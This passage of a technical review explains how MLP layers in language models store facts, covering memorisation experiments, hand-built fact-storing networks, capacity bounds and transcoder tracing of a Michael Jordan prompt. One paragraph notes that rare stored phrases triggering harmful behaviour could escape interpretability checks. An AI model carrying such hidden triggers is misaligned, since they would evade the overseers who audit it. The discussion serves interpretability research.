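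These results support part of the argument from Google DeepMind, because the networks that memorized operated on microfeatures. But they also had a regular layout that a person can describe in a sentence, so memorization doesn't always produce a structure that is hard to read. The task makes a regular layout easier, since the network only has to reproduce its input, not attach an arbitrary label to it. Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorization naive and expect it to be too simple for real models.

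Networks that memorise arbitrary labels seem to differ from one training run to the next. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 image classifiers from different starting weights on the same randomly labelled photographs. All of them learned the training labels almost perfectly, but they made confident, conflicting predictions on new images. With the correct labels, disagreement stayed low. If training on random labels always produced the same algorithm, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, the networks should have agreed on new images too. A full explanation of one memorising network may therefore not apply to another that has learned the same labels.

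However, the entries are not wholly independent. According to the formula Attri and Guth fitted to their results, a network had to process each image about 59 times to reach 95% accuracy on 3,125 randomly labelled images, but only about 36 times with 50,000. Larger sets also involve more weight updates per pass, which could explain the difference if training needs a fixed number of updates to get started. But the number of passes also fell when they kept the updates per pass constant by using larger batches and higher learning rates. They don't know the cause, and leave open whether the same holds for facts in language models.

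### Structure that the network did not need

A network may represent irrelevant macrofeatures even if it doesn't need to. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise pairs of neighbouring points in a large graph with many separate paths branching from one centre. Each pair is an arbitrary fact, and knowing the pairs on one path doesn't help with those on another. A lookup table would be enough to store them.

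Suppose one path runs a–b–c and another d–e–f. With a lookup table, the network gives each point an arbitrary vector and stores the neighbouring pairs in a separate matrix. The score for a and b is high, and the score for a and c is zero because they never appeared together. The network could instead give a, b and c similar vectors, and d, e and f similar vectors in another direction. The dot product of a and c is then high too, though no training example connects them. This method is less precise about which points on a path are neighbours, but it contains a macrofeature, namely which path a point belongs to.

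The transformers developed the second kind of memory. Even when they were trained on neighbouring pairs alone, their vector for the end of a path was closer to the first point of its own path than to the first points of other paths. They developed this geometry even though they had room for a lookup table. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the points' vectors in tests on tiny graphs, the same networks could store the pairs as a table. On one of these graphs, a wide network formed a table within two training steps but took around 100 to develop the geometry.

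This is the strongest evidence against the third premise, because meaningful structure emerged from facts that the network only had to memorise. It may not help much with athletes, because the graph that links 1,500 names to three sports is just three hubs with names around them. Grouping names by what they connect to yields only the sport. Such structure seems more likely where facts form chains, such as a player's team, the team's city and the city's state. The evidence so far comes from artificial graphs, not from language models trained on text.

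### Whether anyone can list the table

If the lookup table is the only complete account, researchers would want the table itself. To write the sum of microfeatures, they must already know the inputs. They can try every possible two-token name, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and a small circuit can process them all. Four tokens allow about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations, which is far too many to try.

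An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested whether having an MLP's weights can make up for not knowing its inputs. The experimenters trained MLPs to recognise 16 secret strings of zeros and ones, then tried to recover the strings using several kinds of search. Some searches started from strings derived from the neurons' weights. Each search was limited to about 2% of the work needed to try every possible string, enough for blind guessing to find 0.3 of the 16 on average. The table gives the average number of strings the best method recovered. SwiGLU is the gated design most newer language models use.

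| Hidden layers | ReLU, random wrong strings | ReLU, near misses | SwiGLU, random wrong strings | SwiGLU, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 4.25 | 13.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 0.25 |

Whether a search could find the secrets depended mostly on the wrong strings used in training. When these were random, a network could respond weakly to strings that resembled a secret, and a search could follow increasingly strong responses toward it. When the training data also included strings only a few digits away from a secret, the network had to reject them, and in deeper networks this removed the weak responses that the search relied on. The developers also trained a transformer to read the secrets directly from the weights of thousands of such networks. For three-layer networks and 64-digit strings, its 16 best guesses included 1.82 of the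 secrets on average.

These methods failed, but others might succeed. Real names are also much easier to guess than random digits, since a researcher can take a list of athletes from Wikipedia and test each one. The experiment is therefore more relevant to content that nobody would think to test. It also shows that a network can be correctly described as a lookup table even when the contents of the table remain unknown.

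### Sealing off the lookup

Nanda and colleagues recommend studying the vectors that the early MLP layers produce without trying to explain how the layers compute them, as researchers already do with the embedding table. For example, researchers would study how the vector at "Jordan" represents his attributes and how later layers use them. The text before a name has little influence on the early layers, so what they mainly do at the name is probably supply facts about it. The team expects most of the computation that matters for practical questions to happen later in the network, and invites others to look for cases where this approach fails.

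The same overview counts the result as evidence against the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering a whole model. A commenter, LawrenceC, agreed and added the example of canary strings, which are unique random strings that people place in documents to check later whether a model has trained on them. Language models can often reproduce some of these strings, and a random string has no macrofeatures. LawrenceC now places most of his hope for ambitious interpretability in uses that don't require understanding factual recall. He suggests that researchers might recognise the circuits behind a dangerous capability even if they can't tell how the model looks up the facts involved, or what all those facts are.

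The main objection to treating the lookup as a black box is that, without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact the layers supply. Nanda and colleagues raise this objection themselves in a footnote, and reply that one can measure how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. This works for common facts but is a poor test for rare ones. If a stored phrase matters once in a billion tokens, missing it changes the average loss by a hundred-millionth, even if the loss on that token changes by 10. A phrase that triggers harmful behaviour could be that rare, and the researchers who ran the string experiment had such triggers in mind. They suggest that interpretability researchers might do better to use the training data to predict what a network will do with new inputs.

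Google DeepMind's team also suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. The result would be trivial for a network trained only to reproduce a list. But a language model memorises facts as a by-product of predicting text, so the method could reveal which documents a fact came from.

Isolating the lookup also requires a boundary between memorised content and everything else. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that this boundary may not lie between early and late layers, at least in image models. The researchers trained a classifier on correct labels and attached one extra layer to predict a random label assigned to each training image. The extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly from the classifier's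 final features, but almost none from the features after the first layer. The features that the network uses to generalise therefore also identify individual training images.

*Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for the boundary in the weights instead. Suppose changing the weights in one direction adds 5 to the loss on a single example in 10,000, while a change of the same size in another direction adds 0.1 to the loss on every example. The average loss rises by 0.0005 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The method uses this difference to find directions that few examples depend on, and suppresses them to remove memorised content without having to read it. Those directions also contain rarely used skills, so the method doesn't isolate stored facts.

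## MLPs built by hand to store facts

Researchers can try to build a lookup instead of taking a trained one apart. They use a formula or fixed rules, rather than training, to choose weights that store a list of facts, then compare the network with a trained one of the same size. If the hand-built network stores as many facts, its designers understand at least one way an MLP can do so. This approach could succeed even if memorization has no readable steps.

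### How many facts could fit

Fact capacity is the largest number of facts a network of a given size can store at a stated accuracy. A counting argument limits it. Suppose a network must be able to store any assignment of M possible answers to F names. There are M^F such assignments, and each needs its own setting of the weights. A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) settings, so

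bW ≥ F log₂ M

Storing one of 1,000 possible answers for each of 10,000 names takes about 100,000 bits, or 50,000 parameters at 2 bits each. If the number of answers grows along with the number of names, F, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as F log F.

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) ask how a transformer's weights could store an amount of information roughly proportional to the number of parameters, as trained transformers have done in experiments. They note that parameter counts alone can be misleading, because some older constructions store N labels with only about √N parameters but need about √N bits for each parameter, or about N bits in total.

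### A sum of outer products

The simplest hand-built memory is the key-value matrix from the explanation of ROME,

W = Σ_t v_f(t) k_tᵀ

where k_t is the vector for name t and v_f(t) is the vector for its answer. To look up name i, one multiplies W by k_i and picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. The score of answer j is

Σ_t (v_j · v_f(t)) (k_t · k_i)

If all vectors have length one, the term for name i adds 1 to the score of the right answer. The terms for all other names are interference.

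Suppose Michael Jordan's key is (1, 0), Babe Ruth's is (0.6, 0.8) and George Brett's is (0.6, −0.8), and the vectors for basketball and baseball are at right angles. When the memory looks up Jordan, basketball scores 1. Ruth's and Brett's keys each overlap with his by 0.6, so baseball scores higher, at 1.2.

No other matrix would do better with these keys. Jordan's key is the sum of the other two divided by 1.2, so any linear map's output for him is the sum of its outputs for Ruth and Brett, divided by 1.2. If baseball scores highest in both of those outputs, it also scores highest in his. The problem disappears if the three men have different answers, such as birthplaces whose vectors are at right angles. Jordan's key then gives his own birthplace a score of 1 and the other two 0.6 each.

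For their result on linear memories, Nichani and colleagues therefore assume that no two names share an answer. They also draw all the vectors at random from a sphere in d dimensions. Two such vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so each interfering term is about 1/d. The signs are random, so the terms from N facts add up to about √N/d. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the typical interference is 0.1, which is small compared with the right answer's score of 1. With a million facts it would be 1, and the memory would fail. Capacity therefore grows roughly as d², the number of entries in the matrix. A logarithmic factor reduces it somewhat, because the right answer's score has to exceed the largest of many interfering scores, not just a typical one.

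If every name instead had its own coordinate, the matrix could store only d facts. Random vectors let it store more through superposition, because the output can contain small errors as long as the right answer still scores highest. The matrix is also easy to learn, since with a suitable loss, a single step of gradient descent from zero produces exactly this sum of outer products.

### Adding a nonlinearity

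For an MLP with m neurons, Nichani and colleagues prove that the capacity grows almost in proportion to md, again the number of parameters. They give the first layer random weights and choose the second so that the output is approximately

Σ_t v_f(t) (k_t · k_i)^p

for some power p. A match with the name's own key stays at 1, while an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 when p is 3. When they trained both kinds of memory by gradient descent, the number of associations the networks could hold at 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicts.

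The proof's bound is much looser than these experimental results. It guarantees storage only when the network has about (log F)¹¹ times as many parameters as the counting limit, and for 10,000 facts that factor is roughly 40 billion. The proof therefore describes how capacity grows but gives no useful estimate of how large a real network has to be.

The same group also proved that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either attention or the MLP, provided the chosen part has enough parameters. This fits the evidence that attention stores some facts in trained models, but it doesn't explain why so much of the lookup happens in MLP layers. They also found that a simplified attention model goes through a stage in training, which they call hallucination, when it uses only the relation. If asked for an athlete's sport at that stage, it would give each sport a probability equal to its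 overall frequency, whoever the athlete was.

An MLP can store facts so that every neuron is readable, but it has to be large. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) give every subject, relation and answer a vector at right angles to all the others, and use neurons that square their input. For Marie Curie and Poland, one neuron's key is the sum of the vectors for Curie and for every relation that links her to Poland, and its value is the vector for Poland. Given Curie and "nationality", this neuron outputs 2² = 4, while her neurons for other countries output 1. If no two subjects share an answer for the same relation, the right answer scores 4 and every other answer scores 2.

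Two more neurons for each pair let this memory work in reverse, retrieving the relation from the subject and answer, or the subject from the relation and answer. But the memory needs three neurons for every combination of subject and answer, or three million for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. Huang and colleagues chose this design for its simplicity because they wanted to study how fine-tuning teaches a model to use facts it already stores.

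### A short code in place of the full answer

An MLP can save parameters by computing a short code for each answer and then expanding it. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) do this with the gated layers common in newer models. An encoder maps each name to the code for its answer, and a linear decoder turns the code into a full-length output vector.

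Their simplest encoder takes names made of two tokens, which it receives as a vector with 1 at the first token's coordinate, −1 at the second's and 0 elsewhere. With three possible tokens, the pair (2, 3) is x = (0, 1, −1). The encoder computes the sum of the entries of

ReLU(x) ⊙ (Ax)

ReLU(x) is (0, 1, 0), so only the second neuron contributes. Putting −5 in row 2, column 3 of A stores the number 5 for this pair, because the second neuron then outputs (−5)(−1) = 5. The matrix A is a table with a row for each possible first token and a column for each possible second token.

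Most keys don't have this convenient form, so for general keys Dugan and colleagues choose the gate's weights at random. Once the gate is fixed, the output depends linearly on A, so requiring each name to produce its assigned number gives one linear equation per name. If A has at least as many entries as there are names, this system of equations almost always has an exact solution. The gate and A together use about two parameters per name for each number in the code.

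The decoder determines how long the code has to be. Dugan and colleagues compress each desired output vector with a random matrix and expand it with the matrix's transpose. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so the right answer still scores highest if the code's length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. Multiplying this length by the number of parameters needed per code entry gives F log M parameters, up to a constant, which matches the counting limit.

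The constant depends on how easily the answer vectors can be told apart. An answer's own vector isn't always the best output for it. Suppose the right answer is (1, 0) and a competitor is (2, 0). The output (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and 2, so the competitor scores higher. The output (−1, 0) gives −1 and −2, which puts the right answer first. Dugan and colleagues define decodability as the smallest margin between a right answer and a competitor when every output is the best possible, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors. In their bound, halving decodability makes the code four times as long. Decodability accounted for more than 97% of the variance in the MLP size needed to store a fixed number of facts, both for their construction and for trained networks.

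That result suggests that the construction and training face a similar constraint, but the construction needed about 20 times as many parameters as a network trained by gradient descent to store the same random facts. Training the encoder and decoder separately narrowed the gap to about four times. Most of the inefficiency therefore comes from the formulas for the weights, and less from splitting the task into two parts.

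### The Hebbian construction

In July 2026, some of the same researchers returned to the sum of outer products. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give each neuron two random vectors a and g and set its activation to

(a · x)(g · x)

The Hebbian method stores a fact by taking the outer product of the answer's vector and the neuron activations for the name, then adding it to the weights. It is called Hebbian after a classic rule for learning associations, which strengthens connections between things that are active together.

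Averaged over the random vectors, the dot product between the activations for two names is the square of the dot product between their keys. In the example with three athletes, the overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36. Baseball now scores 0.72 for Michael Jordan and basketball scores 1, so the nonlinear memory picks the correct sport, which no matrix could do.

Garcia and colleagues study the margin, which is the right answer's score minus a competitor's. With random keys and answers, they prove that the smallest margin over F facts is at least

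1 − C √(F log F / (md))

for some constant C. The 1 is the signal and the second term is the interference. The margin stays positive if md, and with it the number of parameters, grows as F log F. This is the optimal rate when counting parameters, although with limited precision the total number of bits picks up another logarithmic factor.

Their most efficient version uses least squares to fit the vectors to the keys and answers, instead of choosing them at random. It also corrects for directions that many activations share, much as ROME does with C⁻¹. They report that it still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same number of facts. The earlier 20-fold gap came from a different test, so the two figures don't exactly measure the progress between the papers.

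*MLPs are Hebbians* takes its title from a more general theorem. If you record any MLP's outputs on a sufficiently varied set of inputs, then build a Hebbian memory of those input-output pairs with the same correction for shared directions, the memory equals the MLP on every input. The proof is a few lines of algebra and doesn't depend on how the MLP got its weights. The theorem therefore also holds for an MLP that adds numbers or has random weights, and it doesn't show that the chosen inputs are the ones training stored. Google DeepMind's observation that any network is a sum of lookup tables over a finite list of inputs has the same limitation.

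### Using the memory inside a transformer

An MLP that returns the right answers for exact keys may still be useless to a language model, because attention passes it a mixture of the name and its context. Dugan and colleagues tested this with strings of meaningless tokens that contain one key. They froze a fact-storing MLP inside a one-layer transformer and trained the rest to output the key's answer. To check that the transformer was using the MLP, they then swapped in an MLP that stored different facts and measured accuracy on those facts.

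The transformers passed this test only after changes to the standard design, such as removing residual connections and holding some of the attention matrices fixed. Rescaling badly spread answer vectors let an MLP store more facts, but the transformer could retrieve a smaller share of them. The MLPs that were harder for the transformer to use were also more sensitive to small changes in their input.

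Garcia and colleagues explain the difficulty by the size of the margin. They inserted trained MLPs of increasing width, each meant to store 2,048 facts, into a transformer. The MLP alone got every answer right as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the whole transformer reached the same accuracy only once that margin was clearly above zero. Inside a transformer, their best construction needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP.

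Swapping the MLP can also edit facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about 16,384 books and their authors, with a frozen MLP that stored the facts. They then assigned new authors to 10% of the books, built a new MLP for the complete revised list and replaced the old one with it. The table compares this with editing methods that change the existing MLP. All values are percentages. Specificity is accuracy on the unchanged books, and the score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

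| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the MLP | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 48.2 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.4 | 0.3 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| ROME | 83.4 | 83.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The MLPs in this comparison were trained with gradient descent, so the table isn't evidence for the hand-built weights. A second test used the paper's own construction, which needed twice as many neurons. In that test, swapping scored above 98%, and the best other method scored 84.7%.

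Swapping has a large advantage in both tests because it starts from the complete list of facts. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a language model's MLP layers do other work that a replacement would have to preserve. The transformer was also unusually easy to edit this way because it treated each title and each author as a single token and had a separate small module to handle the wording of the sentences.

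### Random token pairs and silent neurons

These constructions receive a finished key for each name, while the MLP layers of a language model have to combine several tokens. A challenge posted on a forum in July 2026 focuses on this combining step. The task is to map random pairs of tokens to random labels, which a network can only do by memorising them. The experimenters tested many variants of a one-layer transformer and found that the MLP mattered most for capacity. They could replace attention with a sum of the two token vectors without losing facts, and this often increased the number stored.

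The stripped-down network resembles the reduced version of Pythia 2.8B, but with one layer instead of five. Each neuron adds a weight for the first token to a weight for the second and applies ReLU. A final matrix then turns the activations into a score for each label. The challenge is to set this network's weights without gradient descent so that it stores as many facts as a trained one.

The experimenters' own solution assigns each label a set of neurons. A neuron usually belongs to several sets, but no two labels have the same set. All of a label's neurons must be inactive whenever that label is correct. This is a weaker condition than having them respond to the label's own token pairs and no others, which a sum of two token weights usually can't achieve. Each neuron has a negative weight into the scores of its labels.

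Suppose label A uses neurons 1 and 2, label B uses 2 and 3, and label C uses 1 and 3, all with output weights of −1. For a pair whose label is A, neurons 1 and 2 have an activation of 0. If neuron 3 has an activation of 0.7, A scores 0 and B and C each score −0.7, so the network picks A. If neuron 3's activation is also 0, all three labels score 0 and the network can't pick out the correct one.

Using inactive neurons for the code is convenient because ReLU turns every negative input into exactly zero. If the code relied on active neurons instead, a wrong label with a few very strong activations could outscore the right one with many weak ones.

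At 90% accuracy, the hand-built network stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than a trained one, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the networks grew. At 100% accuracy, the gap widened with size. When the experimenters kept the hand-written input weights and trained only the final matrix, the network stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than the fully trained one at either accuracy. Training the final matrix therefore closes much of the gap at 90% accuracy, and the rest must come from how the input weights combine the tokens.

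In trained networks, labels seem to correspond to patterns of active neurons rather than silent ones, and the proportions of active and silent neurons look roughly reversed, though both observations were made by eye. The hand-written input weights are all 1, 0 or −1. A network trained on only as many facts as the hand-built one could hold, which was fewer than it could have stored, had similar weights, clustered around zero, a positive value and a negative value. In a network trained on as many facts as it could store, these clusters had mostly blurred together.

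The experimenters also tried adapting the construction by Dugan and colleagues. In preliminary tests, it stored more facts than their half-trained network but far fewer than a fully trained one. They preferred their own approach because the construction solves a large linear system to get exact outputs, which seemed unlike anything gradient descent would learn.

One of them later commented that AI agents working on the challenge had found hand-coded solutions about as good as the trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. He was holding the solutions back until he had checked them further, so the claim is unverified.

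A hand-built MLP that stores as many facts as a trained one wouldn't necessarily reach the limit of the architecture, because gradient descent can fail to find weights that store more. In the experimenters' tests, one variant of the transformer learned at most 504 facts. A reader copied into it the weights of a similar network that had learned 672 facts, and the variant then answered all 672 correctly.

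### An exact table with four neurons

The experimenters can build a layer that stores every possible pair without errors if it has one more neuron than there are tokens. For example, three first names and three surnames give nine people, each assigned an arbitrary sport, labelled 0 for basketball, 1 for baseball or 2 for football.

| | Cole | Hill | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
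| Carl | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The network has one neuron for each first name and a fourth whose activation is always 1. The first name selects its own neuron by making the other two inactive. "Adam" adds 0 to Adam's neuron and −10 to Ben's and Carl's, which keeps them inactive whatever the surname is. The surname adds each first name's label, plus one, to that name's neuron. For "Hill", the labels in the Hill column are 0, 1 and 2, so it adds 1 to Adam's neuron, 2 to Ben's and 3 to Carl's. The extra one distinguishes label 0 from an inactive neuron.

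For Adam Hill, the inputs to the three neurons are 1, 2 − 10 = −8 and 3 − 10 = −7. After ReLU, only Adam's neuron is active, with activation a = 1. The output weights then give label l the score

logit_l = 2(l + 1)a − (l + 1)²

The first term comes from the selected neuron and the second from the neuron that is always on. The formula equals a² − (a − (l + 1))², so the label whose l + 1 is closest to a gets the highest score.

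| Name | a | Basketball | Baseball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Hill | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Ben Hill | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carl Hill | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The entries for Adam and Ben under Cole and Hill are the earlier case that no linear readout of summed names can reproduce. This network only memorises, but it has a readable step because each of its first three neurons represents a particular first name. Reading the remaining weights only recovers the nine entries of the table.

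The researchers doubt that trained networks work like this, because only two neurons are active for each fact. The construction would also need 50,001 neurons for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, while each of the five Pythia layers that look up sports has about 10,000.

### From random facts to language models

Real facts differ from random ones in ways that could make them easier or harder to store. Many athletes share a sport, which caused the linear memory to fail, but an athlete's team determines the sport, which saves space. The counting limit applies to arbitrary facts, so a network can store more facts than it allows when some follow from others. Huang and colleagues mention a 2026 design by Ravfogel and colleagues whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. No network with a fixed number of bits per parameter could do this for arbitrary facts with arbitrary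 embeddings, so the design must use structure in the facts or information already in the embeddings.

Language model embeddings are clustered rather than random, which increases interference. Garcia and colleagues extend their bound to arbitrary embeddings by adding factors for how crowded the keys and answers are, and for whether the same facts interfere on both sides. The number of parameters needed grows with the square of the combined penalty, so doubling the interference relative to the signal quadruples it.

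They checked this with vectors from a real model, Qwen3-0.6B. They recorded the inputs and outputs of a middle MLP layer on Wikipedia text, sampled up to 16,384 pairs, and treated each input as a key and its output as the answer. The MLP size needed to get 98% of the pairs right still grew roughly as F log F. This is evidence that the scaling holds for vectors with realistic geometry. But the pairs came from randomly chosen tokens, not from people's names and their sports. The test also doesn't show that Qwen's own weights follow the Hebbian rule.

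There is also direct evidence that Pythia works differently from these designs, which all store facts with a single layer of neurons. In Pythia, most of the nonlinear combination of first name and surname passed through several layers. Garcia and colleagues name multi-layer models as a next step.

Even if a hand-built network could store as many facts as a trained one, that wouldn't settle how trained networks store them. The Hebbian memory, the encoder with its short codes and the sets of silent neurons have little in common internally. Yet the number of facts each can store grows at about the same rate as in trained networks, at least when the silent neurons need only 90% accuracy. Any scheme that stays within a constant factor of the counting limit will show that growth, so similar scaling is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Similar weights and activations, and similar errors when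 the networks are given more facts than they can store, would be stronger evidence.

The developer who reported the AI agents' results says he cares most about finding facts, which means distinguishing memorised content from general structure in one set of weights. A hand-built MLP could help test methods for this, because its designer knows exactly which facts it stores and how.

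## Decomposing trained MLPs into learned features and weight components

There is no list of the facts that a trained MLP stores. A Google DeepMind team searched for them in Pythia 2.8B one neuron at a time, but in superposition a single neuron helps process many unrelated names, so neurons may be the wrong unit to study. Other researchers train auxiliary networks to find better units, either in a model's activations or in its weights.

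Better units make the lookup easier to understand only if there are fewer of them than the facts they explain, just as the same carrying step works for many sums. A separate unit for every athlete would only repeat the lookup table row by row, though it could still be useful, for example for deleting a fact.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at "Jordan", and computes

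a = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec a

The vector a usually has many more entries than x. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. In the earlier example of five sports spaced around a circle, a good autoencoder would have five features, even though the stored vector has only two coordinates, and would activate only the "basketball" feature for Michael Jordan.

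Such a dictionary describes what the stream contains at one point, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer put it there. Suppose one autoencoder finds the features "Michael" and "Jordan" before a layer, and another finds "plays basketball" after it. In the two-neuron example from the start, adding "Michael" to a stream that already contains "Jordan" raises the basketball coordinate by 3, but adding it to a stream without "Jordan" changes nothing. The effect of "Michael" on "plays basketball" depends on what else the neurons receive, so no fixed weight connects the two features.

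A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layer. It has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. Each feature has one vector that it compares with the residual stream and another that it adds to the stream. A "Michael Jordan" feature could then apply the nonlinearity itself, staying at zero unless both names are present. At a single token position, the connection from one feature to another in a later layer is the dot product of the earlier feature's output vector and the later feature's input vector, which is the same for every prompt.

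In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. In their cross-layer design, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active at a typical token. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the model gave the same top prediction on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because the group excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

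### Tracing one fact through the features

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder by adding back whatever it missed at each layer and token, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their values on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output. The group draws its computation as a graph whose nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible next tokens.

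An edge is the earlier node's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later node. For example, if a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5 to a basketball feature, the edge is 3. If other features contribute 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the basketball feature receives 3.5 in total. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph does not show what produced its value.

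One of the group's case studies is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and passes through features that promote sports in general, including football. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and passes through basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Some features at the name also affect the answer directly, through attention alone. This agrees well with the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, in which the model answers "basketball" because both the subject and the relation support it.

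The group checked the graph by suppressing features in the original model. Suppressing either the Michael Jordan features or the sport features had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other set of features, as expected of parallel paths. Suppressing the basketball features in between also had a large effect. These checks are coarse, since the group usually changes several features at once and reports the range of layers with the largest effect. In a broader test, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good one layer later but became much worse over many layers.

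The least clear part of the graph is the lookup itself, at the token "Jordan", where Ameisen and colleagues describe a complex set of mechanisms. They assembled the "Michael Jordan" group by hand from a layer 1 feature that already identifies the full name, features that respond to "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Jordan and unrelated things. One feature of this last kind is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

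A cross-layer transcoder can hide intermediate steps, so the layer 1 feature doesn't show that the model recognises Jordan in a single step. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in layer 1 and hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. In Pythia 2.8B, most of the nonlinear combination of names passed through several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder could make such a process look like one early feature.

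### One feature per person

A feature for Michael Jordan can account for several facts about him. It would also have a meaning of its own, since it would represent the person the tokens refer to. But even if one such feature supplied all nine facts that Google DeepMind tested, its output weights would still hold a separate entry for each fact, and none of those entries would help the model recall facts about Tim Duncan.

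A single feature that recognised hundreds of basketball players would do better on the counting test, but it could not work directly on the summed name tokens, because it would also respond to swapped names such as "Michael Duncan". It would have to come after features that had already combined the names, and its incoming connections would amount to a list of players.

Ameisen and colleagues found that addition also needs such intermediate features, but these are shared across sums. One kind is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, which covers 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In the 18-layer model, they counted 2,931 features that were prominent on these 10,000 sums, and most of the connections between the features are interpretable. In the Michael Jordan graph, by contrast, the shared features are the celebrity ones, which don't determine a sport, and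 the basketball ones, which come after the lookup.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has one shared mechanism closely related to recall. Some of its features promote declining to answer, and features for known entities suppress them. The group found this by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin". A few features therefore apply to very many names, but they only affect whether the model tries to answer.

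The number of features also depends partly on the method. A larger dictionary can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A very large transcoder might therefore have one feature per athlete even if the model does not. A small one would have no features for less famous athletes, and their facts would end up in the error nodes.

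Many of the largest connections between features are meaningless because they join features that are never active together. So although the connections are fixed, the whole table can't be read from them just by listing everything that feeds into "basketball". The group filters out the meaningless connections by multiplying each connection by the earlier feature's average activation, weighted by how active the later one is. This correction also hides rare facts. Suppose a star and an obscure player have equally strong connections to "basketball", and each has an activation of 1 whenever the name appears. If the star accounts for one in 100 of the tokens where the basketball feature is active and the other player for one in a million, the star's corrected connection is 10,000 times larger.

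Beckmann proposes a way to test whether connections of this kind store facts or detect patterns. For each output feature k, one divides the largest incoming weight by the sum of all incoming weights, ignoring signs:

CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

A value near 1 would suggest that a single input retrieves the feature, and a value near 0 would suggest that many inputs combine to produce it. This test could work for an attribute that belongs to one person. But if 500 players each had an equal connection to "plays basketball", the ratio would be 1/500, and the test would misclassify 500 separate retrievals as a combination of inputs.

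### Splitting the weights

A transcoder is a different network from the MLP it replaces, so it may reach the same output in another way. Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and splits its weight matrices into simple parts:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix that adds u_c to the output in proportion to the input's component along v_c. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, so the method searches for one in which only a few parts matter on any given input.

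*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an early form of the method to two sentences that GPT-2 small completes correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition needed 96 parts for these two facts. Three of the parts, all in the first MLP layer, were each specific to one athlete. Two were active on pieces of Bryant's name and one on "Woods". Removing an athlete's parts from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict his sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other athlete.

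Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stored the facts. But damaging the representation of a name would also make the sport harder to recall, and the first MLP layer of Pythia 2.8B acts largely as a second embedding table. They also report that after the edit, GPT-2 small could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer. This doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the prompt doesn't contain his name, so a part that responds to "Woods" has nothing to respond to.

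### Ruling out invented tables

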